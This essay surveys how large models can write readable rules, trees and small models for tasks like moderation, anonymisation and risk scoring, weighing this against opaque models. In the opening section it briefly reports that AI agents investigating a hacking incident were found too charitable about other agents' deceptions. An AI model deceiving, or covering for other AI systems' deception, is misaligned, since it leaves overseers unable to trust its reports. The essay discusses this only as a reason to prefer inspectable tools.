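# Which safety-relevant tasks could be handled by transparent programs and models written by large AI models

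## What a transparent artifact is and how a large model writes one

A transparent artifact is a program, rule set, tree, formula or small statistical model whose whole decision logic a person can read, and that runs without calling a large neural network. Credit scorecards and keyword spam filters are old examples. Experts used to write them by hand, and in *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) identify this labour, rather than accuracy, as the main problem with rules. A large model (here, a large neural network such as a language model) can now write one in minutes from a description of the task and some examples.

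The alternative is to have the large model do the task itself every time. It will often do better than a small program, but its decision logic sits in billions of parameters that nobody can read, so people have to sample its outputs to learn how it behaves. They can read a small program in full before it decides anything. The choice comes up in filtering content, approving loans, controlling machines, scoring a robot's behaviour during training, and grading other models' work, for which a large model can write a grading program (a program judge) once. It also comes up in investigating AI systems. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a 2026 hacking incident involving AI agents, its researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns that sorted the messages. The agents could have sorted the messages directly, but *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn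 Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) points out that METR had found such agents too charitable about other agents' deceptions.

### One moderation queue, two designs

Reddit, a discussion site, has more than 100,000 communities, whose volunteer moderators want some posts removed and others held for human review. One design, used in Reddit's Rules Hub, has a large model check every post. Moderators state a rule in plain language, and the model judges whether each post or comment matches the rule's intent, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Reddit had tried it in over 700 communities by August 2026, though Android Authority (2026) adds that the company was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

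The other design calls the large model once, when the moderator writes the rule. vibe-mod's *A field guide to deterministic moderation* describes a Reddit add-on that works this way, using the example "Send brand-new accounts' short posts to the mod queue." The software first prompts the moderator to clarify "brand-new," which could mean an hour old or a month old. It then compiles the clarified rule into two conditions: the account is less than 24 hours old, and the post has fewer than 40 words. Once the moderator has read and approved the conditions, ordinary code checks the account age and word count for each post without calling a model. Compiling the rule costs about $0.0003.

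Reading the compiled rule can also reveal errors in the translation from English. In one of vibe-mod's own examples, a request to queue posts with excessive emojis becomes a test of whether more than a fifth of the characters fall outside ASCII, the basic English character set. This rule would queue a post in Russian or Japanese even if it contained no emojis. A moderator who reads the rule can spot the error in seconds, but a language model judging each post directly would probably not have made it.

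### The forms an artifact takes

The examples below all concern the same queue, with illustrative thresholds. A rule set is a list of if-then conditions, possibly weighted, that together give a decision:

```
IF account_age_hours < 24 AND word_count < 40 THEN send to queue
IF link_count > 3 THEN remove
```

A decision tree poses one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question. The decision is whatever stands at the end of the path:

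```
account under 24 hours old?   no  -> publish
                              yes -> more than 3 links?   yes -> remove   no -> queue
```

A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up the values of one curve per input, each of which can be plotted separately. Its formula is g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), where the x's are the inputs, β is a constant and each f is a curve. The function g converts the expected outcome, E[y], to a scale on which the curves' values can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is usually the logarithm of the odds.

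```
log-odds of spam = -2.0 + f1(account age) + f2(links)
f1 = 1.5 in the first day, 0 afterwards;   f2 = 0.8 for each link beyond the second
```

A post with four links from an hour-old account scores −2.0 + 1.5 + 1.6 = 1.1, which gives a 75% chance of spam. Because the contributions are added together, a reader can study each curve on its own. If all the curves are straight lines, the GAM is an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

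A formula can combine inputs in ways that a sum of curves cannot:

```
risk = links / (1 + account_age_in_days)
send to queue if risk > 0.5
```

Four links from an account opened today give a risk of 4, and the same four links from a year-old account give about 0.01. A short program, finally, can work out quantities of its own before deciding. This one flags a post that links twice to the same site outside an approved list:

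```
outside = [link.domain for link in post.links if link.domain not in ALLOWED]
return len(outside) != len(set(outside))
```

### How to tell whether it works

An artifact can fit the examples used to write it and fail on everything else, so it has to be scored on held-out data, meaning labelled cases that were not used in writing it. Suppose 1,000 held-out posts include 50 spam posts, and a rule flags 40 posts, 30 of them spam. The error rate is the share of all cases that the rule gets wrong, here 3% (10 innocent posts flagged and 20 spam posts missed). A rule that never flags anything would have an error rate of only 5%, so a low error rate doesn't show that a rule catches spam. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are spam, 30 of 40 or 75%. Recall is the share of spam posts that the rule flags, 30 of 50 or 60%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),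 here 67%, and is low if either one is low.

GAMs and some other artifacts give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, researchers often report AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of spam caught against the share of innocent posts flagged at each cut-off. AUC equals the chance that a random spam post scores higher than a random innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

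### Write, score, revise

Most systems in which a large model writes an artifact use a similar loop, and RuleChef is a simple example. Kovács and colleagues tested it mainly on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, in which human annotators had marked eight types of personal information for removal. The first prompt describes the task and the permitted outputs and includes labelled examples. The model responds with a batch of rules written as regular expressions, which are patterns that match text of a given form.

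Ordinary software then discards patterns that do not compile or that match every text. It runs the rest on the training examples and sorts the failures into missed passages, false alarms and wrong labels. It prompts the model again with the current rules, the score for each rule and a sample of the failures. The model proposes a patch, and the software tests it on a held-out fifth of the data. The software keeps the patch only if F1 on the held-out data does not fall or precision rises, and then starts the next round. The main run took fewer than 20 calls to the model and about 12 minutes. The resulting rules took 0.6 milliseconds per document, compared with roughly 1,500 milliseconds for prompting the large model directly.

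One surviving rule matches "no." followed by four to six digits, a slash and two to four more digits, which is how the court numbers its applications. It was right 86% of the time on the held-out data. When two rules of equal priority disagree about a passage, the one with the higher Wilson lower bound is used. This bound is an estimate of a rule's accuracy, lowered to allow for small samples. At the usual 95% level, a rule with two correct matches out of two gets 0.34 and a rule with 95 out of 100 gets 0.89, so the second is preferred even though its raw accuracy is lower.

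Kovács and colleagues also added the parts of the loop one at a time. They split the information into types that follow a format (dates, quantities, reference numbers) and types defined by their meaning (people, organisations, places, personal attributes and a miscellaneous class).

| Version of the loop | F1, format types | F1, meaning types | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no revision | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
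| Revision without the held-out check | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| Revision with the held-out check | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| The same, with a model steering eight rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

A single prompt gets respectable date patterns and next to nothing for people and places. Revision helps the meaning types a great deal but damages the format types, because the model starts writing patterns that fit the particular failures in front of it; the held-out check repairs that. These are single runs, and repeated runs vary by about 3 points, so the difference between 83.5 and 81.7 means little. The drop from 36 rules to 9 at almost no cost is more interesting, since somebody has to read them. (With only three steered rounds, though, F1 on the meaning types fell to 35.9.)

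A person can also give feedback in the loop. The researchers read the rules and found that the one for quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. They pointed this out in one sentence of feedback, and after a 92-second repair round the F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. vibe-mod relies almost entirely on human review because it has no labelled posts to score against. The moderator looks at a dry run on recent posts, and the rule then runs for 24 hours in a shadow mode in which it cannot act.

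### Aug-imodels

The idea of using a language model during fitting but not during prediction is older than RuleChef. *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023) is an early general statement of it, under the name Aug-imodels. The language model supplies knowledge about words, and standard statistical fitting produces the decision logic.

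Their method Aug-Linear deals with short runs of words such as "not bad". An ordinary linear text classifier learns a separate weight for each phrase, so it learns little about rare phrases and nothing about ones missing from its training data. Aug-Linear passes each phrase separately through BERT, a language model from 2018, which turns it into an embedding φ(x), a list of numbers that captures something of how people use the phrase. Fitting then finds one list of weights w that all phrases share:

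g(E[y]) = β + wᵀ Σ φ(xᵢ)

Each phrase contributes a single number, wᵀφ(xᵢ). The user can compute these numbers in advance, store them in a dictionary and discard BERT. To make a prediction, the model looks up the phrases in a text and adds their numbers. In a model of film reviews, anyone can look up "not" and "bad" and see that each counts against the film, while "not bad" counts in its favour. It remains unclear why BERT gave "not bad" the embedding it did, but the decision no longer depends on BERT. The exception is an optional setting that estimates weights for phrases absent from the dictionary, which requires BERT's embeddings at prediction time.

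A companion method, Aug-Tree, uses the language model GPT-3 to add related words or phrases to the questions in a decision tree. A split on "not good" might also check for "bad", "poor" and "dull", as long as the split separates the two groups at least as well after each addition as it did before.

Singh and colleagues' Aug-Linear averaged 87.7% accuracy across four text-classification datasets, compared with 83.4% for the best older transparent method and 92.9% for BERT after further training on each dataset. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy on the same held-out data between a transparent artifact and the best black-box model (a predictor whose logic nobody can read from its parameters). With BERT as the black-box model, Aug-Linear cut the gap from 9.5 points to 5.2. BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, so the gap to a current model may well be wider.

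### How much a person can actually read

Systems called "interpretable" differ a lot in what people can check. In vibe-mod's two-condition rule, a moderator can read and check all of the decision logic, and nothing else affects the outcome.

In *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) build decision trees in which a language model, given a written prompt, answers the question at every branch. For example, a moderation tree might have the model judge whether a post insults anyone and, if so, whether the target is another user, and remove the post only if both answers are yes. Wang and colleagues call such trees fully interpretable because a person can read the prompts and apply the same rules. They liken the model's handling of raw text and images to human perception, which nobody can fully explain either. That argument is fair if the aim is to teach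 people what the model has learned from the data, but much weaker if the aim is to inspect the system. Someone who has read the whole tree still cannot tell how the model will answer "does this insult anyone?" for a sarcastic post, or whether the answer will change when the vendor updates the model. "Partly transparent system" is a better name, because the final decision rule is readable but its inputs are judgments that an opaque model makes each time the system runs. RuleChef also becomes only partly transparent if its operator switches on deferral, which passes inputs that no rule matches to a large model.

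A transparent model can also be too long to understand as a whole. An Aug-Linear dictionary holds an entry for every phrase in the training data, which comes to 201,404 entries for three-word phrases in one dataset of tweets. Each entry is clear, but reading them all at one second each would take 56 hours, and the reader would forget the early entries before finishing. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton distinguished transparency of the entire model, which he called simulatability, from transparency of its individual components, which he called decomposability. The dictionary is decomposable but not simulatable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that people also cannot work out a decision in their heads when a model has a very large number of simple rules.

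Pruning can sometimes make such a model small enough to inspect. In the tweet data, 89% of the three-word phrases occur only once, and dropping them would still leave about 22,000. Other methods produce small models from the start. For example, CLIPPER, a rule learner by Kumar and colleagues, produced rule sets with median sizes between 4.5 and 13.5 rules.

Researchers have also begun to measure readability. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GPT-4o can answer questions about a fitted model's behaviour from its printed text alone, such as what the model predicts for a given input. Plain linear regression passed 69% of the tests, and TabPFN, a neural network for tables, passed 17%. GPT-4o had trouble even with a three-input linear equation when it had to find the input that would produce a desired output. People might find different questions difficult.

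### Which tasks are candidates

A transparent program needs the inputs that decide its task to be named signals, such as account age or link count. vibe-mod offers 34 such signals, but none for whether a post is off-topic. A request to queue off-topic posts therefore compiles into a check for an existing off-topic label, so somebody else must have made the judgment first. The court decisions show the same divide. Kovács and colleagues' learned rules beat direct prompting of a large model on the format types, but on the meaning types no version of the rules got past an F1 of 47.8, while direct prompting reached 57.4.

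The target has to be checkable, because the loop can only score answers that someone can mark right or wrong. RuleChef can use another model's answers in place of human labels. On a set of bank customers' queries, 50 such answers yielded 40 rules that covered about half of the 200 test queries at 96% precision. However, rules learned this way will tend to copy the other model's mistakes. The target should also be stable. If spammers learn to wait two days, a rule that catches accounts under a day old will miss them until someone notices and rewrites it.

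This checking is possible because the set of outputs is limited. vibe-mod can take only nine actions, so a moderator can confirm that every path through a rule ends in an acceptable one. Nobody could do that for a program that wrote replies to users whose posts had been removed.

Errors must also be serious enough to justify reading the program, because reading is now the part that takes the most effort. A rule that labels posts from low-karma accounts as "new" hardly needs an audit, but rules that anonymise court judgments do. On 127 complete judgments, RuleChef's 22 rules found 83% of the direct identifiers (details that identify a person on their own) and so left about one in six in the text. A clerk who reads the 22 rules can work out which kinds of name they can't match, and a court has good reason to pay for the afternoon this takes.

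## The case for handing tasks to transparent artifacts

A court that anonymises its judgments with readable rules may lose some accuracy, but Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that transparent models lose no accuracy on many high-stakes decisions. A more ambitious proposal, constructability, would have large models write entire AI systems in ordinary code, including ones for jobs that only neural networks do well today. Rudin's argument depends on a property of noisy data, while constructability depends on programming becoming very cheap.

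### Explanations of black boxes

Organisations often deploy a black-box model and then fit a second, simpler model to explain its decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this practice. The second model can't agree with the first on every case, or the organisation wouldn't need the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people who receive the explanations can't tell which.

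An explanation can also predict a model's decisions well and still give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, and that COMPAS seems to use its inputs nonlinearly. A linear model might therefore need race to predict the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it. The formula is a trade secret, so outsiders can't settle the dispute by reading it.

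People also make more mistakes with complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They could hardly miss such an omission in a model like this one:

```
IF age 18-20 and male                     -> predict arrest within two years
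ELSE IF age 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences  -> predict arrest
ELSE IF more than 3 prior offences        -> predict arrest
ELSE                                      -> predict no arrest
```

An algorithm called CORELS derived this list from records in Broward County, Florida, where its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

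With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Readers can also spot parts of the list they object to. For example, it predicts arrest for every 18-year-old man, whatever his record, and a defence lawyer can challenge that in court.

Rudin finds that complex models usually have no significant advantage in accuracy on structured data with meaningful inputs, and she limits her claim to such data. Part of her evidence is her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But people who could interpret the models found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. If that is typical, comparisons on fixed datasets understate how well readable models can do. The project was unusually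 messy, though, with some accounting records dating from the 1890s.

She proposes a legal ban on deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Why an accurate simple model is likely to exist

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. In 2001 he named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of a crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

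R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the class of models considered, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f* is the best model in F, and θ is the tolerance.

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), seven methods were compared on a loan-default dataset that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition. The methods, which included logistic regression and an eight-layer neural network, had AUCs between 0.757 and 0.806, and a readable additive model had the highest. The models differed in how much they relied on one input, an external estimate of risk. Scrambling it raised the loss of an ensemble of boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive model by 1%.

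If every complex model has a simple one close to it, then a large enough Rashomon set (the set of models nearly as accurate as the best complex one) contains simple models. Close means within some distance δ, which could be measured by how often two models' predictions differ. Every ball of radius δ centred on a complex model then contains a simple model. If four such balls fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set contains at least four different simple models. A very small set may have no room for even one ball.

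Much depends on the assumption that a simple model can always closely match a complex one. Rudin and colleagues defend this by noting that shallow decision trees can approximate deeper ones, and that any ensemble of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But the deeper tree may be far too large to read, so the assumption still needs checking on each dataset. It held up well on the FICO data, where a seven-leaf tree, found in 8.1 seconds, was right about 72% of the time, about as often as the best black boxes.

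Noise tends to make the set of near-best models large. If two borrowers have identical records and one repays while the other defaults, no model can predict both outcomes. Random outcomes like these make a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so a complex model is more likely to fit chance patterns in its training data and do worse on new cases. An analyst who notices this on held-out data will switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction of the models is close to the best.

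Semenova and colleagues recommend running several standard algorithms as a quick test before searching for a readable model. If the algorithms all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the search is likely to succeed.

Practitioners saw this pattern long before anyone had a theory to explain it. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin recounts a reply to Breiman from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, now FICO. Hoadley found that models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data. His additive scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for noisy problems.

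### Where the argument from noise stops

Rudin does not apply the argument to tasks whose labels contain no randomness. A photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair. She puts computer vision and language processing in this group and accepts that enormous neural networks dominate both. In the moderation queue, predicting whether a new account will turn out to be a spammer resembles predicting a loan default, while judging whether a post insults someone is closer to recognising a chair.

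A second limit is important when large models supply the training labels. Rudin and colleagues note that imitating an already chosen model usually involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, because that model is a fixed and complicated function. The Rashomon argument therefore supports fitting a small model to records of who repaid their loans, but it gives no reason to expect that a small program can reproduce a large model's judgments about insults.

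Where the argument applies, users can choose among the good models. Rudin and colleagues describe software that displays the 1,365 best small decision trees for the COMPAS data, so that an expert can pick one that agrees with what is known about the subject. Computing such sets has taken a lot of time and memory, but *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) reports an algorithm that usually recovers almost the whole set with orders of magnitude less of both.

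*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the Rashomon effect to object to explanations of neural networks. Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of many equally good networks, and another training run could produce one that works quite differently. This is a serious problem for scientists who want to learn about the world from a model. It matters less to an inspector, who needs to know how the deployed system decides, even if that system was chosen arbitrarily.

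### Cheaper programming

Coding models can now do much of the work of building readable models. Rudin worried that many organisations had no analysts who could do this. Kumar and colleagues argue that compact classifiers are short programs, so a coding model can search for them without being limited to one form, such as a tree.

*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to choosing which start-up founders to fund. A large model writes rules about founders' attributes instead of judging each founder. Statistical software then checks whether the founders a rule selects succeed more often than average, whether chance could explain the difference, and whether the rule applies to enough founders to be useful.

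*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) makes the general case that when a model produces code instead of answers, the code is its own explanation, and after validation it runs the same way every time without hallucinating. But the model can still make mistakes when it writes the code. For example, vibe-mod's test for emojis would have wrongly caught posts in Russian on every run.

### Constructability

*From Deep Learning to Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposes using AI-written code for much larger systems. Developers would start with a plainly coded system, and large models would improve it by submitting code changes (pull requests) for reviewers to accept or reject. A household robot might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. Where plain code is too hard to write, a small neural network could do a narrow job instead.

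Reviewers of a transparent program could find the part that sets its aims, and trace any behaviour to the change that introduced it. The closest existing system Segerie and Gédéon cite is Voyager, in which a language model plays Minecraft by writing functions as it goes. They propose instead that reviewers check the full set of functions before the program runs and delete any that look dangerous, such as one for fighting humans. They describe the proposal as speculative.

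Their best evidence that such a program could become very capable without becoming enormous is Stockfish, a chess engine that used no deep learning before 2020. Between versions 1.0 and 10, its Elo rating rose from 2748 to 3528, while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines. With that lead, version 10 should take about 99% of the points in a match against version 1.0. However, chess has exact rules and an unambiguous result, so Stockfish's developers could test each change by playing thousands of games. They added a neural network in 2020, so plain code did not remain the best option even in chess. Segerie and Gédéon also cite Eureka, a system in which a language model wrote short reward functions that outperformed those of human experts.

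The rest of the case is about labour. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, took about 100 person-years of work. They compare this with a forecast that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of work, which they consider comparable to the effort behind Google's entire codebase. They also estimate how much code it might take to represent a person's knowledge. Someone who learned one concept a minute, day and night, for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, roughly the size of Apple's macOS. It might be possible to write a program of that length, but no single person could read it all, so many reviewers and automated checks would have to replace full inspection.

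An obvious objection is the Bitter Lesson, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that methods which exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Segerie and Gédéon answer that a method can follow the lesson by using computation and search, without deep learning. Large models that write, test and revise millions of lines of code would use plenty of both. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a search restricted to readable programs would find anything as good as a trained network.

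Segerie and Gédéon treat this as the crux, which they call "non-connectionism scalability". They ask whether high and general performance needs large connected networks or whether more modular systems could match it. Their benchmark is whether plain code or a hybrid could beat AlphaZero, a neural-network system that plays Go and chess, or the early language model GPT-2. Researchers have extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. This is encouraging because some of what a network learns can evidently be put in a form that people understand, but the researchers did not turn the concepts into code.

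### The flower prototype

Segerie and Gédéon also built a small image recogniser to see whether a hard visual task splits into parts that people can check. It decides whether a photograph shows a flower, using one class from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They divided a flower into a head, leaves and a stem, and the head into petals and a central disk. They used software to cut the photographs into segments and trained a small network to recognise each part.

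| Component | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Flower head, from the petal and disk detectors | 85% | 25 |
| Leaf | about 90% | 960 |
| Stem | about 90% | 960 |
| Whole flower, from the parts above | 76% | 25 |
| Single ordinary network, for comparison | 92% | 1,000 |

Half of the test images showed flowers, so guessing would score 50%. The current version of the post gives a score of 76% for the whole system, though a reader's comment quotes 79%, probably from an earlier version. The modular system made three times as many errors as the ordinary network, even though it had roughly twice as many parameters, not counting the petal and disk detectors.

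The modularity worked quite well. Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal detector with one trained separately on slightly different data, and accuracy did not noticeably fall. They could also see which part had failed on a particular image. But the prototype hardly tests the central proposal. Its parts are trained networks rather than code written by a large model, and people had to sort the image segments by hand because the early 2024 language models that Segerie and Gédéon tried were too unreliable. Current models could probably do the sorting.

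### Statements from 2026

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) offers better evidence that coding models can improve a plain program over many rounds. Weng argues that hand-written rules failed in the past mainly because they took people too much work to maintain. Each new rule broke an old case, until nobody dared to delete anything. Coding agents make that maintenance practical.

In one experiment, OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a program to play Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks out bricks. The program got stuck at 387 points because it kept returning the ball along the same path. Codex found the loop in a recording and added a rule that shifts the aim after a long stretch without points, which raised the score to 507. Anyone can read that rule and see why it helps. Further changes raised the score to the maximum of 864. But Weng cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet in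 pure Python without a neural network, and suggests using small networks for perception and code for the rest.

A connected network can also be readable, at least when it carries out a known procedure. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had agents write the weights of small networks instead of training them. On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, the strongest agent's networks all got every held-out example right. A fresh session of the agent, given only a 200-word description of each network, could rebuild an equally accurate one.

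The agents did worse where they had no algorithm to copy. Their best classifier of film-review sentiment relied on 1,515 hand-written word patterns, and their paraphrase detectors did worse than always giving the most common answer. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 50% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 82% for a simple classifier fitted to data. Success may therefore depend less on connected networks than on whether any person or model can state a procedure for the task.

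In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) shares Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations but does not want language models to be readable throughout. These models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Yang argues that if every direction had to stand for a single concept, the number of concepts a model could hold would grow linearly with its size instead of exponentially. Yang instead proposes "generative interpretability", which requires a model to pass through several readable checkpoints before each output. People or software can inspect and change these checkpoints.

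In Yang's example, an AI agent handles a customer's request for a refund. The company can correct the amount at a checkpoint before any money moves. The system is partly transparent because a neural network still works out the amount. A reviewer can stop a refund of $5,000 on a $50 purchase, but will have more trouble catching a plausible amount that the network produced for a bad reason.

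## The case for keeping large or opaque models

Defenders of opaque models think a company can protect its customers better by comparing a few thousand of its agent's refunds with the amounts owed than by reading the agent's checkpoints. They also argue that hand-built methods have tended to fall behind as computers got faster, and that someone can read a program without understanding it.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

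The philosopher Alex John London made the argument from testing in 2019, using medicine as his example. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and named London as the figurehead of one of two camps. They found no consensus and no trend towards one.

London argues that explanations are valuable in fields like structural engineering, where engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes involved. Doctors rarely know this much about the causes involved in their treatments. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and lithium for half a century without knowing why it steadies mood.

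Plausible explanations have done a lot of harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were getting more lung cancer and dying more often than the control group.

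London therefore puts accuracy first. A less accurate test misses more disease or sends more healthy people for needless procedures, and doctors' own judgments are often as opaque as a neural network's. If 1,000 people in a screening programme have a disease, a black-box model might find 900 of them and a readable one 850. Anyone who chooses the readable model then has to show that being able to read it prevents at least as much harm as the 50 additional missed diagnoses cause. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models without such evidence "a lethal prejudice". But if the readable model also finds 900, as Rudin would expect on most structured data, London's argument is no reason to reject it.

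London also answers a well-known warning about black boxes. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was accurate, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care could have killed people. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that nobody should use it for anything else without validating it for that use. That rule only helps if someone notices that the two uses differ. Testing the network on held-out records from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, since the asthmatics in those records usually got intensive care too.

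### What the testing has to cover

London proposes much more than scoring a model on held-out data. Developers would test it on several datasets from different settings and look for the circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. They would then run a prospective trial, which follows new patients and compares the model with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Regulators would limit the model to the uses for which it had passed testing, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, and hospitals would keep auditing it.

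Even a good trial reveals little about rare failures. If a system makes serious errors at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is 5%, p ≈ 3/n, so 3,000 cases without a serious error are still consistent with a rate of one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million by the same standard would take about three million cases without a serious error. Reading a program's code can sometimes rule out an error for every possible input. For example, a moderator may be able to confirm from reading a rule that it never deletes a post.

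Another weakness is that a model that works in one setting may fail in another. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who think that trial results carry over to new settings less reliably for models than for drugs. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but it couldn't grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can compare their patients with the training data without reading the model, and that a rational-looking explanation can still be wrong. The Thai case supports them, since a readable model would also have needed decent photographs.

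Their reply is weaker when people adapt to the system, as spammers do to a new filter, because last month's test results may no longer apply.

It can also be hard to say which of two decision-makers is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that the answer can depend on how finely the cases are divided. For example, a model might be more reliable than doctors across all patients but less reliable for patients over 80. Also, whenever a vendor updates the model, some of the evidence about its reliability applies only to the earlier version.

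Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy. They want thorough testing by default and a separate decision about whether each tool also needs an explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often don't resemble ordinary patients, so it helps if developers can discard an implausible model before a trial starts. They also reject the comparison with drugs, noting that only specialists may operate radiography machines because someone has to understand how the machines can fail. Their argument is persuasive when the readable model is about as accurate as the black box. When it is clearly worse, they leave the decision to case-by-case judgment, which doesn't resolve London's point about the 50 missed diagnoses.

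### The Bitter Lesson

A readable model that matches today's best black box may not match next year's. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and methods that use far more computation for search or learning eventually do better. Sutton attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper. Researchers plan as if they will always have today's computers, so adding knowledge looks like the only way to improve.

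His first example is chess. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Programs had similar success at Go 20 years later, once they combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning has since moved the field further away from built-in human knowledge. In vision, neural networks have replaced the detectors that researchers used to write for edges and simple shapes.

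Stockfish, the chess engine that Segerie and Gédéon cite as evidence for plain code, no longer uses handwritten code to evaluate positions. Its developers removed that code in Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, and left the job to neural networks. Stockfish 19, from 2026, also uses a network, though its design still includes some human knowledge, such as new input features that describe pairs of pawns.

The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks that Deep Blue was a hybrid of search and human knowledge. It searched about 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them with roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. One feature, which was critical in the second game against Kasparov, gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file blocked by a pawn if that pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), adds that neural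 networks need plenty of human ingenuity too, because people design their architecture and assemble their training data. These are good objections to the idea that human knowledge is useless, but they don't help much with inspection, because a network can be unreadable even if people designed its architecture.

Nielsen also points out that nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator or an operating system, which matters more for handing tasks over to transparent programs. If people can state an exact procedure, a learned model adds little.

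### When a large model writes the rules

Sutton was writing about knowledge that people put into programs by hand, whereas large models can supply more rules as computing power grows. Segerie and Gédéon base their answer to his lesson on this difference. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether millions of AI researchers might make handcrafted solutions sensible again. Sutton asked in return why anyone would bring in other agents' expertise, when AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge and learning from experience. But he also said that the lesson describes 70 years of history and doesn't have to hold for the next 70.

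It isn't clear whether language models support the bitter lesson. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* counts GPT-3 and its successors as confirmation, because generic networks trained on vast amounts of text overtook rules informed by linguistics. Sutton told Patel that these models use massive computation but also absorb a lot of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to surpass them. If he is right, a rule that a language model writes from what it has read has the weakness he described in 2019.

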